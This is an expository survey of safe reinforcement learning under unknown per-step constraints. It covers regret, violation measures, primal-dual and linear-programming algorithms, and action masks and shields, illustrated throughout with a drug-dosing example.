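# Safe-action sets learned online in constrained reinforcement learning: strict avoidance of unsafe actions and regret guarantees

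## The problem: learning to act when unsafe actions are not known in advance

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid actions that are too dangerous to take. In the version treated here, the agent is not told at the start which actions are unsafe and must learn this from noisy measurements while it acts.

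Ordinary trial and error works badly when unsafe actions are not known in advance. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all of the theory of sequential decisions assumes that an agent can recover from any error and so can try everything. Standard algorithms for choosing among a fixed list of options begin by trying each one at least once. But a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving better afterwards. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, add the examples of power-grid blackouts and robots that a single bad action can damage. The same problem arises in phase I trials, where doctors look for a tolerable dose of a new drug. According to *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020), a safety constraint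 is essential in real trials, but earlier work that treated these trials as learning problems had not explicitly included one.

### States, policies and episodes

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, such as a car's position, speed and nearby traffic. It picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The goal is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

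In the problems considered here, the agent acts in episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon. Over K episodes, it takes a total of T = KH actions. It keeps its data between episodes, so it can act better in later ones.

To this model Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, add a second number. The cost c(s, a) measures how dangerous action a is in state s, and the limit τ is the value that the cost must not exceed. The safe-action set of a state contains all the actions that respect the limit there:

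safe actions in s = { a : c(s, a) ≤ τ }

A safe policy chooses actions from this set in every state and at every step. The agent knows τ and which actions exist, but not the costs, rewards or transition probabilities. After each action it observes a noisy measurement of the cost, and it must use these measurements to learn which actions are safe.

Because measurements are noisy, an agent cannot be certain about an action it has only measured. Guarantees therefore come with a small failure probability δ, which the user chooses. Strict safety means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action taken during learning has a mean cost within the limit. Amani and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in their simulations.

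Because that definition limits only the mean cost, a safe action can still exceed the limit in some rounds. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) simulated an algorithm that keeps only the mean cost within the limit, in a model where stronger actions also make the outcome more variable. The realised cost exceeded the limit in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on how tight the limit was. The paper's proposed algorithm constrains the realised cost instead, and reduced this to 0.02%. Most guarantees in the field still concern the mean, and in what follows an action counts as safe if its mean cost is within the limit.

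### A dosing example

Suppose an agent must choose a dose x between 0 and 1 for each of many similar patients in turn. Dose x has reward x, the benefit to the patient, and mean cost 0.8x, its toxicity. A dose is safe if its mean cost is at most 0.4, so the safe-action set runs from 0 to 0.5, and the best safe dose is 0.5.

The agent knows that toxicity rises in proportion to the dose, but it does not know that the slope is 0.8. If the slope were 0.4, the full dose would be safe, but if it were 1, any dose above 0.4 would break the limit. The agent does know that dose 0 is safe, because it causes no toxicity whatever the slope.

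This example has only one state, and each patient is an episode with a single step. Researchers call such a problem a bandit, after the slot machine. Real versions are more complicated. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the right dose also depends on features of the patient, such as blood pressure or laboratory results. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) describes a trial of drug cocktails in which medical experts set several limits that must all hold for every patient.

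In this example, an agent can easily stay within the limit by always giving dose 0, but it then gives up 0.5 of benefit with every patient. It also never improves, because a cost reading at dose 0 is the same whether the slope is 0.4 or 4, so the agent learns nothing about the slope however many patients it treats. Similarly, the agent in Liaw and Plaut's model may abstain from acting, which is harmless but reveals nothing about what acting would have brought.

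Reward alone is easy too. Dose 1 earns the most, at a mean cost of 0.8, twice the limit, for every patient.

Having both is difficult because the agent must give doses above 0 to learn the slope, but the slope determines which of those doses are safe.

### Regret

Regret puts a number on how much an agent loses by not knowing. It compares the agent with the best safe policy, the one that somebody who knew all the costs, rewards and transition probabilities from the start would choose. Write V*(s₁) for the total reward that the best safe policy is expected to earn in an episode starting from state s₁, and V_k(s₁) for what the agent's policy in episode k is expected to earn. Then

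regret after K episodes = the sum over k = 1, …, K of [ V*(s₁) − V_k(s₁) ]

In the dosing example, each patient adds 0.5 − x to the regret, where x is the dose. A dose of 0.3 adds 0.2, and a dose of 0.5 adds nothing. Regret is measured against the best *safe* policy because an agent that obeys the limit could never match one that ignores it. With this baseline, an overdose lowers the regret, and a dose of 1 lowers it by 0.5. Low regret is therefore a sign of good performance only if the agent is also known to be safe.

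Always giving dose 0 produces a regret of 0.5T after T patients. Such regret is linear: it grows in step with the number of rounds, and the average loss per patient never shrinks. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that regret divided by T goes to zero. Many results in this field have regret that grows like √T, and the difference soon becomes very large:

| Patients treated (T) | Total loss with dose 0 every time | Total loss if regret is √T | Average loss per patient if regret is √T |
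|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The square root appears because the error in an average of t noisy readings shrinks roughly like 1/√t. If the agent's loss in round t is proportional to its remaining error, the loss shrinks each round but never reaches zero, and the total over T rounds is proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T, which is close to 2√T.

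Other rates also qualify. For the one-state problem, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, ask "at the bare minimum" that regret divided by T go to zero. Their algorithm has regret of order √T if the best safe action lies a known distance inside the limit, and of order T^(2/3) if it lies exactly on the limit, as dose 0.5 does in the example. Average regret per patient still goes to zero at the T^(2/3) rate, but more slowly than at √T. After 10,000 patients, T^(2/3) is about 464, an average of 0.046 each.

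Such rates leave out constant factors, which can be large. If the regret is really 100√T, the guarantee is no better than giving nobody anything until after 40,000 patients. Even when average regret approaches zero, the learner can still make an occasional bad decision late in learning, because the average covers the whole run.

### Two shortcomings named in 2021

Amani and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2021 paper that some existing methods failed to strictly avoid unsafe actions, and that others lacked regret guarantees for problems in which the agent has to learn the constraint.

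The complaint about unsafe actions concerned a large body of work that limited the total expected cost over a whole episode instead of the cost of each action. While the agent was still learning, these methods could guarantee at best that the number of violations would grow more slowly than the number of actions. In a drug trial, this would mean that overdoses become rarer as the trial goes on.

The complaint about regret concerned methods with the opposite weakness. Several used Gaussian processes, a statistical tool for estimating unknown functions, to explore cautiously in settings where each action has a predictable result. They were approximately safe, but nobody had bounded how much reward they gave up. Other methods assumed that the constraint was known in advance. An agent with no regret bound may stay needlessly cautious forever, like the one that always gives dose 0, and still satisfy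 every theorem proved about it.

Both complaints are about what researchers had proved, and a method with no guarantee may still work well in practice. The complaints apply to problems with several steps and changing states, not to the one-state bandit, for which the 2019 paper had already combined safety in every round with sublinear regret. Not everyone accepts strict safety as the right standard. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* makes a pragmatic case for softer enforcement, arguing that limits in typical applications are not quite as strict as in the mathematics and that the systems tolerate small violations. This argument is plausible for limits on a quality score, but much less plausible for limits meant to prevent collisions.

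In 2021, Amani and colleagues proposed a remedy called SLUCB-QVI, an algorithm that chooses only among actions that the data have already shown to be safe with high probability. They presented it as having no safety violations and regret of order √T. In 2025, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues reported an error in the proof of the regret bound and supplied a repair in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*. The questions to settle are whether earlier methods fell short in the ways the abstract describes, whether the remedy delivers safety and low regret together, and how much prior knowledge it requires to do so.

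Researchers still differ on whether an agent must keep every step safe while it learns. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) divide the work on per-step limits into two groups. The methods of Amani and colleagues and of Roknilamouki and colleagues keep every step safe with high probability, but the agent must know some safe actions or policies from the start. Others, including Zuo and colleagues, assume no such knowledge. They accept some unsafe actions during learning and bound the total amount by which those actions exceed the limits.

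### What kind of evidence there is

Most of what is known about this problem comes from mathematical proof. A typical theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never acts unsafely and its regret stays below a stated bound, provided that the cost is a linear function of known features, extreme noise is rare, and the agent knows a safe action in every state. This guarantee is stronger than any experimental result for problems that meet these conditions, because it covers all of them.

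The experiments are small. Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI on a laptop, using artificial problems with five features and three-step episodes. They averaged the results over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each and counted no safety violations. They also tested a randomised variant on Frozen Lake, a simple game in which the agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid while avoiding dangerous squares. Roknilamouki and colleagues simulated a car merging into traffic.

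Dragazis and Pacchiano came closer to real data by using NASA's measurements of ageing batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost. But they fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the truth, so that their linearity assumption would hold. They left a thorough study of clinical dosing for later.

Simulations like these can show whether an algorithm works as its theorem predicts and how large the constants are in practice. They can't test the theorem's assumptions, because the experimenters built those assumptions into the simulations. In the dosing example, suppose toxicity is mild up to dose 0.3 and climbs steeply after that. An agent that fits a straight line to readings from small doses might estimate a slope of 0.2, conclude that the full dose has a toxicity of only 0.2, and certify it as safe. The theorem would not apply to this drug, because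 its toxicity is not linear in the dose.

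## Why low regret and low total violation still allow unsafe actions

Even when all its assumptions hold, a theorem may bound a quantity from which we can infer little about single actions. Suppose the agent in the dosing example treats 100 patients, alternating between doses of 0.25 and 0.75. The average dose is 0.5, so the total benefit equals that of the best safe policy, and regret is zero. The two doses have mean toxicity costs of 0.2 and 0.6, which average to exactly the limit of 0.4. Yet 50 patients received a dose whose mean cost is 1.5 times the limit.

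Whether this agent looks safe depends on how one adds up its violations. Two totals are common:

net violation = the sum over all rounds of (cost − limit)

positive violation = the sum over all rounds of max(0, cost − limit)

The net sum is zero because the 50 cautious rounds contribute −0.2 each and the 50 dangerous rounds +0.2 each. The positive sum ignores the cautious rounds and comes to 50 × 0.2 = 10. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) calls the offsetting in the net sum "cancellation of errors". *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the objection to it with driving, where avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash.

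| Doses given to 100 patients | Regret | Net violation | Positive violation | Unsafe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 every time | 50 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 in turn | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.51 every time | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 99 patients, 1 to one patient | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Positive violation prevents safe rounds from offsetting unsafe ones, but it combines how often the agent exceeds the limit with how far. The total is similar whether 100 patients each get 0.51, slightly over the limit, or one patient gets the full dose, far over it.

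A bound on positive violation does restrict the number of serious breaches. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the total is at most V, then at most V/ε rounds can exceed the limit by ε or more. In the dosing example with V = √T, at most 500 of the first 10,000 patients can receive a dose of 0.75 or more, and at most 5,000 of the first million. The permitted share falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the permitted number of overdoses keeps growing, and only strict safety rules out every overdose.

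Cancelling affects regret too, so Müller and colleagues also use a "strong" regret, which counts only the rounds that earn less than the best safe policy. For the alternating agent, strong regret is 12.5 instead of zero.

Net violation is still a sensible measure when harm depends on the average. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) give the example of a wireless transmitter whose average radiated power must stay low to protect the user's health and the battery. A burst of power does no damage in this case if a period of low power follows it.

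### Limits on the total cost of an episode

Most of the theory that Amani and colleagues criticised in 2021 uses a model called the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It places the limit on a whole episode:

expected value of [ c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H) ] ≤ B

Here B is the budget for the episode, which is separate from the limit τ on a single action. The expectation averages over randomness in the environment and any randomness in the policy. An episode counts as a violation if its policy's expected total cost exceeds B. Net and positive violation add up the differences between this expected cost and B over the K episodes.

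Planning in a CMDP is harder than ordinary planning, even when all the costs and probabilities are known. In an ordinary decision process, one can work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state. This fails with a cost budget, because the acceptable cost in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs in the others. The standard method instead uses the probability, at each step, of being in each state and taking each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so finding the best policy becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably.

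The best policy under a limit on expected cost may act at random, as Efroni and colleagues stress. If the only available doses were 0 and 1, the best policy with an expected cost of at most 0.4 would choose between them by tossing a fair coin for each patient, with an expected cost of 0.4 and an expected benefit of 0.5.

### Why a price on cost makes policies swing

Linear programs grow with the number of states, so most practical methods take another route. A primal-dual method turns the constraint into a price λ on cost and adjusts the price as it goes:

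1. Set λ to zero.
2. Find a policy that does well on reward minus λ times cost.
3. Run the policy for an episode and estimate its expected cost.
4. Add η × (expected cost − B) to λ, where η is a small step size, and reset λ to zero if it turns negative.
5. Return to step 2.

The penalty for violations rises after a violation and falls after a cautious episode. This approach is attractive because step 2 is ordinary planning without constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives a version where step 2 finds the best policy for the current penalty. Its algorithm runs the loop inside a learned model and then plays a mixture of the resulting policies. Simpler versions play each policy as it is produced.

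In the dosing example, a dose of x is worth x − 0.8λx = (1 − 0.8λ)x when the penalty weight is λ. The best dose is 1 if λ is below 1.25 and 0 if λ is above 1.25, so no value of λ makes 0.5 the single best dose.

Each full dose exceeds the limit by 0.4, so with η = 0.5 it raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.2. The first seven patients receive the full dose, and the multiplier climbs from 0 to 1.4. The eighth patient receives nothing, and the multiplier falls to 1.2. The ninth receives the full dose, and the agent alternates between no dose and the full dose from then on.

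After 100 patients, it has given 53 full doses and 47 empty ones. Net violation is 2.4 and never exceeds 2.8, however long the trial lasts. Positive violation is already 21.2 and grows by 0.4 with every second patient.

This agent knew the slope exactly, so the update rule caused the overdoses, not ignorance of the drug. The Lagrange multiplier divided by η is at least as large as the net violation so far. A proof that the multiplier stays bounded therefore also bounds net violation, but it implies nothing about positive violation.

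Many primal-dual methods move the policy gradually towards better actions instead of jumping to the best one. This makes the swings smaller but does not remove them. According to Müller and colleagues, the average of all the policies approaches the best safe policy, but the policy in use at any moment may keep oscillating around it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same pattern in a simulation of 400,000 short runs, where the policies met the constraints on average but not individually. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), oscillation caused even the final policy of a standard primal-dual method to violate its constraint.

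Müller and colleagues tested the standard method on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high reward tended to go with constraint violation. The method kept violating the constraint throughout the run. A larger step size made the oscillations faster, but no step size made them smaller.

Their remedy is regularisation, which adds two small terms to the objective: a bonus for policies that spread probability over several actions, and a term that pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero. The objective then has a single best combination of policy and multiplier, and the loop can converge to it. They proved that strong regret and positive violation then both grow no faster than K^0.93, the first such result for an efficient primal-dual method. This exponent is close to 1, so leaving out constants, the bound is about 5,200 after 10,000 episodes,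 against 100 for √K. The method did better in simulation than this rate suggests, although with hand-tuned settings.

### From √K violation to none

Efroni and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that linear programming gives a stronger guarantee. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, keeps a set of all models compatible with the data and in each episode plays the best policy for the most favourable of them. Regret and positive violation are both of order √K, and the agent doesn't need a safe policy to start with. Violations occur because the most favourable model can underestimate cost. If the data leave open whether a policy is within budget, the algorithm treats it as within budget and may run it.

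A year later, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, removed the violations by treating reward and cost in opposite ways. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any action with little data, and a penalty to its estimated cost. The agent must know a policy that is strictly within budget, and the expected cost c0 of that policy. It then proceeds as follows in every episode:

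- If the pessimistic estimate of the known policy's cost is not yet below the midpoint between c0 and B, run the known policy and collect more data.
- Otherwise, take all the policies whose pessimistic cost is at most B, and run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

With high probability, a policy's true cost is below its pessimistic cost, so every policy the agent runs is within budget. The first rule guarantees that the agent has a policy to choose when the second rule takes effect.

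Ensuring this safety introduces a factor of 1/Δ into the regret, where the safety gap Δ now stands for B − c0. The leading term is H³√(S³AK)/Δ for S states and A actions, so halving the gap doubles this term. A one-off term also grows like 1/Δ² when the gap is small.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues reported no experiments, but when Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found its performance "singularly bad". The penalties on cost were so heavy that the algorithm fell back on the known policy for long stretches, and its regret grew linearly over a large number of samples. Their algorithm, DOPE, is optimistic about the transition probabilities as well as the reward, which offsets some of the caution about cost. Its regret bound is smaller by a factor of √S, and in their simulations it easily beat the earlier methods.

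Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tightened the penalties again. Their algorithm, DOPE+, removes another factor of √H from the leading term of the regret bound. For a problem with 20 states and 10 steps, the two improvements together reduce that term by a factor of about 14. The researchers also found a small flaw in DOPE, whose proof requires that the penalties never increase, although the published penalties could. A slightly larger penalty fixes this.

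All three algorithms solve linear programs that grow with the number of states, so they are impractical when there are millions of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear program for the case of linear MDPs, where a fixed list of d features of state and action determines rewards, costs and transition probabilities.

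The agent scores each action by its optimistic reward plus a weight times a pessimistic estimate of its safety, and prefers actions with higher scores. A large weight makes it cautious. Before each episode, it uses binary search to find the smallest weight at which the resulting policy passes the pessimistic test. If even the largest weight fails, it runs the known safe policy. The number of times this happens grows only logarithmically with K. Every episode stays within budget, and regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/Δ, with no dependence on the number of states. For simplicity, the proof assumes that only the transition probabilities are unknown, not the rewards or costs. It covers only one constraint.

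Without a known safe policy, an agent cannot avoid violations at the start, but it can keep their total from growing. Liu, Zhou and colleagues offered a second algorithm for this case, with a violation that stays below a constant for any K. However, their theorem bounds net violation, so the alternating doses would satisfy it.

Stradi and colleagues proved the stronger version for positive violation. Their algorithm uses a fixed number of early episodes to find a strictly safe policy, breaking the constraint as it does so, and then keeps that policy as its fallback. Regret is of order √K, but the constant grows like 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the widest margin by which any policy can stay within budget. If ρ is 0.1, this factor alone is 10,000.

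FlexDOME does something similar with a primal-dual method. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) starts from the regularised loop of Müller and colleagues and tightens the budget by a safety margin that shrinks over time. The margin in episode t is proportional to t^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. Zuo, Wang and He chose this rate so that the margin shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover, because under positive violation a large margin in one episode cannot make up for a small one in another. After an initial period, the margin covers the errors in every episode, so positive violation almost stops growing.

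This lowers the agent's reward. An agent that gives up something like t^(−1/6) in each episode t loses about T^(5/6) in total over T episodes. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. In return, the current policy itself converges, not just the average of past policies. Stradi and colleagues do not guarantee that the current policy converges.

The "near-constant" in the title also covers a long initial period, during which the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode. The length of this period grows at least as fast as H⁹, where H is the number of steps per episode. The experiments used five steps, which makes H⁹ about two million episodes. Zuo, Wang and He found the theoretical margin too cautious, so they multiplied it by 0.00001 in those experiments. The algorithm they ran is therefore not quite the one in the theorem,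 although its violations stayed near zero while the two rival methods kept oscillating.

The newest result again concerns agents that know a safe policy. Kitamura and colleagues noted in 2025 that every safe algorithm's regret contained √K/Δ, and that nobody knew whether the 1/Δ was avoidable. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, showed that it is mostly avoidable. Their algorithm first uses the known policy to find a safer one, without ever exceeding the budget, and then works from there. Its regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(Δρ), and they proved that no safe algorithm can do better in their setting, where losses may change arbitrarily from episode to episode. Suppose the known policy has a gap Δ of only 0.01, while a gap ρ of 0.5 is possible. After a million episodes, √K/Δ is 100,000, and the new expression is 2,200.

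| Method | Regret, by episodes and gaps | Violation of the episode budget | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | √K | positive: √K | some safe policy exists |
| OptPess-LP, DOPE, DOPE+ (2021–24) | √K/Δ + a 1/Δ² term | none | a strictly safe policy and its cost |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | K^0.93 | positive: K^0.93 | the size of the gap of some strictly safe policy |
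| Kitamura and colleagues (2025) | √K/Δ + a 1/Δ² term | none | a strictly safe policy, its gap, and linear features |
| FlexDOME (2026) | K^(5/6) | positive: near-constant | the size of the gap of some strictly safe policy |
| Zuo and Stradi (2026) | √K/ρ + 1/(Δρ) | none | a strictly safe policy and an upper bound on its cost |

### What zero violation per episode leaves open

"No violation" in these theorems means that each episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget B, where the expectation includes the agent's own random choices. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm relies on this. At the start of each episode, it randomly picks either the known safe policy, with cost c0, or a promising candidate, and follows that policy for the whole episode. If the candidate's pessimistic cost w is above B, the algorithm picks the known policy with probability (w − B)/(w − c0), which brings the expected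 cost of the random choice down to the budget.

Early in the dosing example, the data allow any slope from 0.4 to 1. The full dose has an optimistic cost of 0.4, so the rule accepts it as a candidate. Its pessimistic cost is 1. With dose 0 as the known safe policy, the probability of giving nothing is (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0) = 0.6. Four patients in ten therefore receive the full dose, at a true mean cost of 0.8, twice the limit. The expected cost of this random choice is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is below the limit of 0.4, so the theorem holds, with no violation counted for any patient.

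Longer episodes can also allow unsafe actions, because the budget limits only the total over the episode. Suppose one patient takes a course of ten doses with a budget of 4, which is ten times the limit on a single dose. Ten doses of 0.5 use up the budget and bring a benefit of 5, and so do five full doses and five empty ones. Both courses are deterministic and have zero regret and zero violation, positive or net. An episode-level guarantee therefore permits either course, even if a single full dose could kill.

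Whether it matters that a limit on total cost allows unsafe steps depends on the kind of harm. Kitamura and colleagues consider limits on every step too conservative for some tasks. For example, a drone may draw a lot of power for a moment as long as it does not empty its battery. A budget for the whole episode suits battery use but not collisions, because a collision happens in a single step. An agent that keeps the cost of every step within τ also keeps the episode's total within Hτ, but an agent that keeps the total within Hτ can still exceed τ at a particular step. Zuo and colleagues note that under a step-wise limit, low cost at one step cannot offset excess cost at another.

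A stepwise guarantee can still allow unsafe actions if it limits only the average cost across states. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee with high probability that every policy their agent runs meets its constraints, whether those apply to episode totals or to single steps. But their stepwise constraint limits the expected cost at a given step, averaged over all the states the agent might be in. Suppose that at step 3 the agent has a 90% chance of being in an ordinary state, where its action costs 0.3, and a 10% chance of being in a rare state, where its action costs 1. The expected cost is 0.37, which is within a limit of 0.4, even though the action in the rare state far exceeds that limit. The safe-action set of Amani and colleagues excludes that action because it contains only actions whose cost is within the limit in the agent's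 current state.

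## What a known constraint makes easy and an unknown one makes hard

A limit on every step is stricter than a budget for the whole episode, but it is easier to plan for if the agent knows the costs. Whether action a is safe in state s depends only on c(s, a) and τ, not on what the policy does in other states, so the agent can remove the unsafe actions from each state and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the rest.

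### Ordinary learning with fewer actions

Write V*_h(s) for the most reward that a safe policy can expect from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so V*_{H+1}(s) = 0. Working backwards from there, the Bellman equation gives the earlier values:

V*_h(s) = max over a in the safe-action set of s of [ r(s, a) + expected value of V*_{h+1}(s′) ]

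Here r(s, a) is the reward and s′ is the next state. The equation for ordinary reinforcement learning is the same, except that the maximum runs over all actions. Amani and colleagues point out that the constrained problem is therefore equivalent to an unconstrained one in which the available actions depend on the state. As long as every state has at least one safe action, there is an optimal safe policy that is deterministic.

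Textbook theory has long covered lists of actions that vary by state, at the price of clumsier notation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, call learning with known lists "statistically indistinguishable from a classical RL problem". Ordinary regret bounds carry over because their proofs never require every state to offer the same actions. An optimistic algorithm computes an upper estimate U(a) for each action, which with high probability is at least the action's true value, and plays the permitted action with the highest estimate. If a* is the best safe action and a is the one played, then

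true value of a* ≤ U(a*) ≤ U(a)

The loss from playing a instead of a* is thus at most U(a) minus the true value of a, the amount by which the agent overestimated a. Playing a produces data that shrink this error, and the errors sum to order √T. The second inequality holds because a* was available to the agent.

LSVI-UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm for linear MDPs, has regret of order √(d³H³T) with d features, and this bound still holds when the algorithm is restricted to safe actions. In their simulations, Amani and colleagues gave LSVI-UCB the true costs, and it earned more reward than their own SLUCB-QVI, which had to learn them.

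### Masks and shields

Programmers usually enforce a known constraint with an action mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks each action as permitted or forbidden. Reboul and colleagues explain that masks are popular partly because graphics processors work fastest when every state has the same number of actions. With a mask, the program keeps the full table of actions and cancels the forbidden entries.

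In a neural network that outputs a score for each action, the mask removes the forbidden actions before the program converts scores into probabilities. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), Huang and Ontañón proved in 2020 that masking leaves the usual training updates unbiased. Without a mask, as the network learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, it also becomes less likely to choose that action in states it has never visited, where the action may be valid.

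*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes masks that stop a robot from driving forward when it senses an obstacle, and masks that restrict traffic lights to legal phases. Another mask removes dangerous lane changes, and adaptive cruise control takes over if no safe action remains. For a continuous action such as a dose, the program can instead replace a forbidden choice with the nearest permitted one, so that a dose of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

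These masks rely on rules that somebody wrote down. A shield derives the rules from a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Write a model containing the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, and mark the unsafe states.
2. For each action in each state, compute the risk, which is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible.
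3. Permit the actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If there are none, permit the least risky.

A pre-shield gives the agent a mask of the permitted actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but the replacements can bias what the agent learns.

The safety model needs only the features that affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a Pacman game in which the coins alone have up to 2²⁸ possible arrangements, about 268 million. The coins don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman, so the safety model leaves them out and has 4,624 states.

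Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how shields perform when the model is exactly right. They used four small simulated tasks, each with an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. The classical shield permits only actions that keep the probability of reaching a bad state at zero.

| Task | States in the model | Chance of a bad state, no shield | Chance with the classical shield | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
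|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 15 | 12.5% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Power management | 797 | 47.9% | 0% | 77.1% |
| Drone delivery, small grid | 1,859 | 24.0% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Drone delivery, large grid | about 87,000 | 91.2% | 0% | 16.0% |

The shield needed the complete decision process, including every transition probability. With that information, the underlying safety calculation took less than a second. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the chance, and the last column shows how restrictive this zero-risk rule can be.

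Shielding is harder when some risk is tolerated than when none is. A shield that checks each action separately might permit 20 actions in a row that each carry a 5% chance of disaster, for a total chance of 64%. Heck and colleagues proved that for any tolerated probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where no shield can stop every unsafe policy without restricting some safe ones. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a fatal action, and the tolerated risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the room it didn't enter. With zero tolerated risk, the classical shield stops every unsafe policy and leaves every safe one alone.

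### Treating the best estimate as the truth

When nobody can supply the costs, the obvious substitute is to estimate them and proceed as if the estimates were correct. In the dosing example, the agent would estimate the slope of the toxicity line and give a dose of 0.4 divided by that estimate. The true slope is 0.8, so the mean cost is

0.8 × 0.4 / estimate = 0.32 / estimate

which is above the limit of 0.4 whenever the estimate is below 0.8. If errors are equally likely in either direction, this happens about half the time.

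More data makes the overdoses smaller but not rarer. A slope estimate of 0.7 leads to a mean cost of 0.457, and an estimate of 0.79 leads to 0.405. If the error shrinks like 1/√t, positive violation grows like √T, the same rate as for some algorithms with guarantees. Yet averaged over many trials, half of all patients still receive an unsafe dose, because the best safe dose lies exactly on the limit and any underestimate of the slope makes the agent exceed it.

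Having many options makes an unsafe choice more likely, because the agent tends to pick actions whose danger it has underestimated. Suppose 20 drugs are all too toxic but more beneficial than any safe drug, and each has a 10% chance of looking safe in the data. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one looks safe, in which case the agent will pick an unsafe drug.

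Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same weakness in shields. They estimated each transition probability by its observed frequency, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and built a shield as if these frequencies were exact. With small and moderate samples, the shield often failed to provide the required probability of safety. Shields that allowed for the worst case within a confidence interval met the requirement, but agents using them earned less reward when data were scarce. The result agrees with the arithmetic, although the test was small, with three random seeds and 15 evaluation episodes per configuration.

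### Why a penalty does not give strict safety

Another common approach subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the agent maximises r − λc for some fixed weight λ. As with the adjustable weight on cost, no fixed weight makes 0.5 the single best dose in the dosing example, because weights below 1.25 favour the full dose and weights above it favour no dose.

Not knowing the slope makes this worse. Suppose the agent knows the benefit of each dose, but knows only that the slope lies between 0.4 and 1. An optimistic agent assumes the lowest slope still compatible with its data. With λ between 1.25 and 2.5, it gives full doses until the data rule out low slopes, then gives none. With λ above 2.5, it gives none from the start and never learns the slope. The agent therefore avoids overdoses only when the weight is so high that it never gives the drug.

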